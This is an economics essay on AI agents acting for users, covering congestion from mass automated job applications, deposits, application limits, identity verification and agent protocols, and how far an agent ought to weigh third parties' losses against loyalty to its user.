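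A large market share gives a developer some reason to restrain its agents. When Cara gained 76 points by applying everywhere, other applicants lost 76 points between them. A developer's own customers would bear about 15 of those lost points if it had a fifth of the market, and about 68 if it had nine-tenths. So a dominant developer that cared only about its customers would still take most of the harm to other applicants into account. It would have no such reason to consider employers' time, unless employers were customers too.

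Developers also can't easily measure the harm. If a developer ran an ordinary A/B test that gave the 100-application feature to one user in a thousand, it would find that the feature raised those users' chance of a job from 10% to 86%, but it would miss the losses to others. A job site can do better because it sees both applicants and employers. It could introduce automated applications in only some regions, as Facebook did with a boost for jobs with few applicants, and compare how many people found work and how long they stayed in their jobs.

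Agents have one advantage over rankers. A ranker must guess that Tom's post is about Ruth, but an agent that writes to Ruth knows who will read the message and can adjust it. It can also ask her whether she wants such messages. But people outside the exchange, such as rival applicants, are as hard for an agent to take into account as for a ranker.

### Fees, limits, labels and defaults

The obvious Pigouvian remedy is a fee for each message, which suits the security reports well. The project could require a $6 deposit and keep it if the report is wrong. A report with a 1% chance of being right would then cost Omar $5.94 on average, more than the $5 he expects to gain. A report with a 20% chance would cost him $4.80 on average, but its expected reward is $100, so he would still send it.

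Charging a fee per application works badly for jobs because a job is worth so much to each applicant. Suppose a job is worth $5,000 to each applicant and everyone sends five applications. A sixth would raise Cara's chance of getting a job by about 1.8 percentage points, which is worth $90 to her, so the fee would have to be about $90 to stop her from sending it. That is far more than the cost of reading her letter, and people without work are the least able to pay it.

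A limit on the number of applications would be fairer. If the job site allows five each, nobody has to compete by sending more, and an employer can again take an application as a sign of real interest. Freelancer.com combines a limit with a price. In 2023 it allowed six bids a month for free, 50 for $4.99 and 100 for $8.95. The last 50 cost about 8 cents each, and the 100-bid plan also included the letter-writing button. The site makes money from bids that employers have to read, so it may well allow more than employers would like.

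Limits fail if one person can open 20 accounts, which is the main reason to identify agents and their owners. Labelling messages as machine-written would help less. Employers on Freelancer.com couldn't tell which letters came from the button, and Cui and colleagues describe detection tools as unreliable, so a label would depend on senders' honesty. Senders would have a reason to leave the label off if employers marked down labelled letters, and employers would learn nothing from it if everyone used an agent. Verifying that each account belongs to one real person would be more useful, even if an agent writes the letters.

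Shared protocols, or common formats for agents' messages and payments, could carry such proof along with any fee or limit. Bansal and colleagues list several, including Google's Agent2Agent for messages and its Agent Payment Protocol, which uses a cryptographically signed "mandate" to record what a user has authorized. A common format alone makes messages easier to send and could add to the congestion. But a protocol could also let an employer's agent reject an unsuitable applicant before anyone writes or reads a letter. It could hold all offers for a minute and deliver them in random order, so that businesses gain nothing by replying a second sooner.

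Considering other people by default works best where the user gives up little. Suppose Nina's agent books tables at three restaurants for tonight and cancels two at the last minute. The extra choice is worth 1 to her, and each of the two restaurants loses 10. With a weight of λ on the restaurants' losses, the extra bookings score 1 − 20λ. A λ of 0.06 is enough to stop the agent from making them, and few customers would leave over it.

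### Loyalty to the user

Suppose instead that Nina's agent is buying a second-hand bike from Omar. Each dollar off the price saves her a dollar and costs him one. With λ at 1, her agent would rate paying $80 and paying $100 as equally good. An agent loyal to Omar would take advantage of this every time, and Nina would have good reason to feel cheated.

People who favour loyalty can compare an agent to a lawyer, who argues for one side and relies on the other side to have a lawyer too. An agent also knows much more about its own user than about anyone else, so it may misjudge what other people want. For example, an agent acting for a tenant might concede money to a landlord who needs it less. A developer that chose a high λ for hundreds of millions of users would be giving up some of those users' interests to help others, without asking them. OpenAI's ban on models pursuing goals of their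 own guards against this.

Many of the people affected have no agent in the negotiation. When Cara's agent writes to an employer, no agent represents the rival applicants. People acting for themselves also face limits that agents don't. Writing a hundred letters by hand takes weeks, and asking for a fifth discount is embarrassing. An agent exactly as selfish as its user will therefore impose more on others than the user did.

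Users may also want their agents to show some regard for others. OpenAI tells its models to assume, unless they have evidence otherwise, that users have a weak preference for kindness and the general flourishing of humanity. In the example, if every applicant's agent stopped at five, employers would save time and no applicant would be worse off.

Agents can avoid part of the conflict by treating transfers differently from waste. When Nina pays $80 instead of $100, Omar loses the $20 she gains, and he was free to refuse, so her agent can fairly push for the lower price. If it books tables she won't use or sends maintainers code that nobody has checked, others lose much more than she gains, and they lose the time before they can refuse. Anthropic's rule for negotiations, to be considerate to the other side without representing it, fits this distinction fairly well.

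The hard cases are those where the user has a lot to gain from wasting other people's time. If Cara is behind on her rent and everyone else's agent sends 100 applications, an agent that stops at five cuts her chance of a job from 10% to 0.5%. It would be unfair to ask that of her alone, so the limit should come from the job site, which can apply it to everyone.
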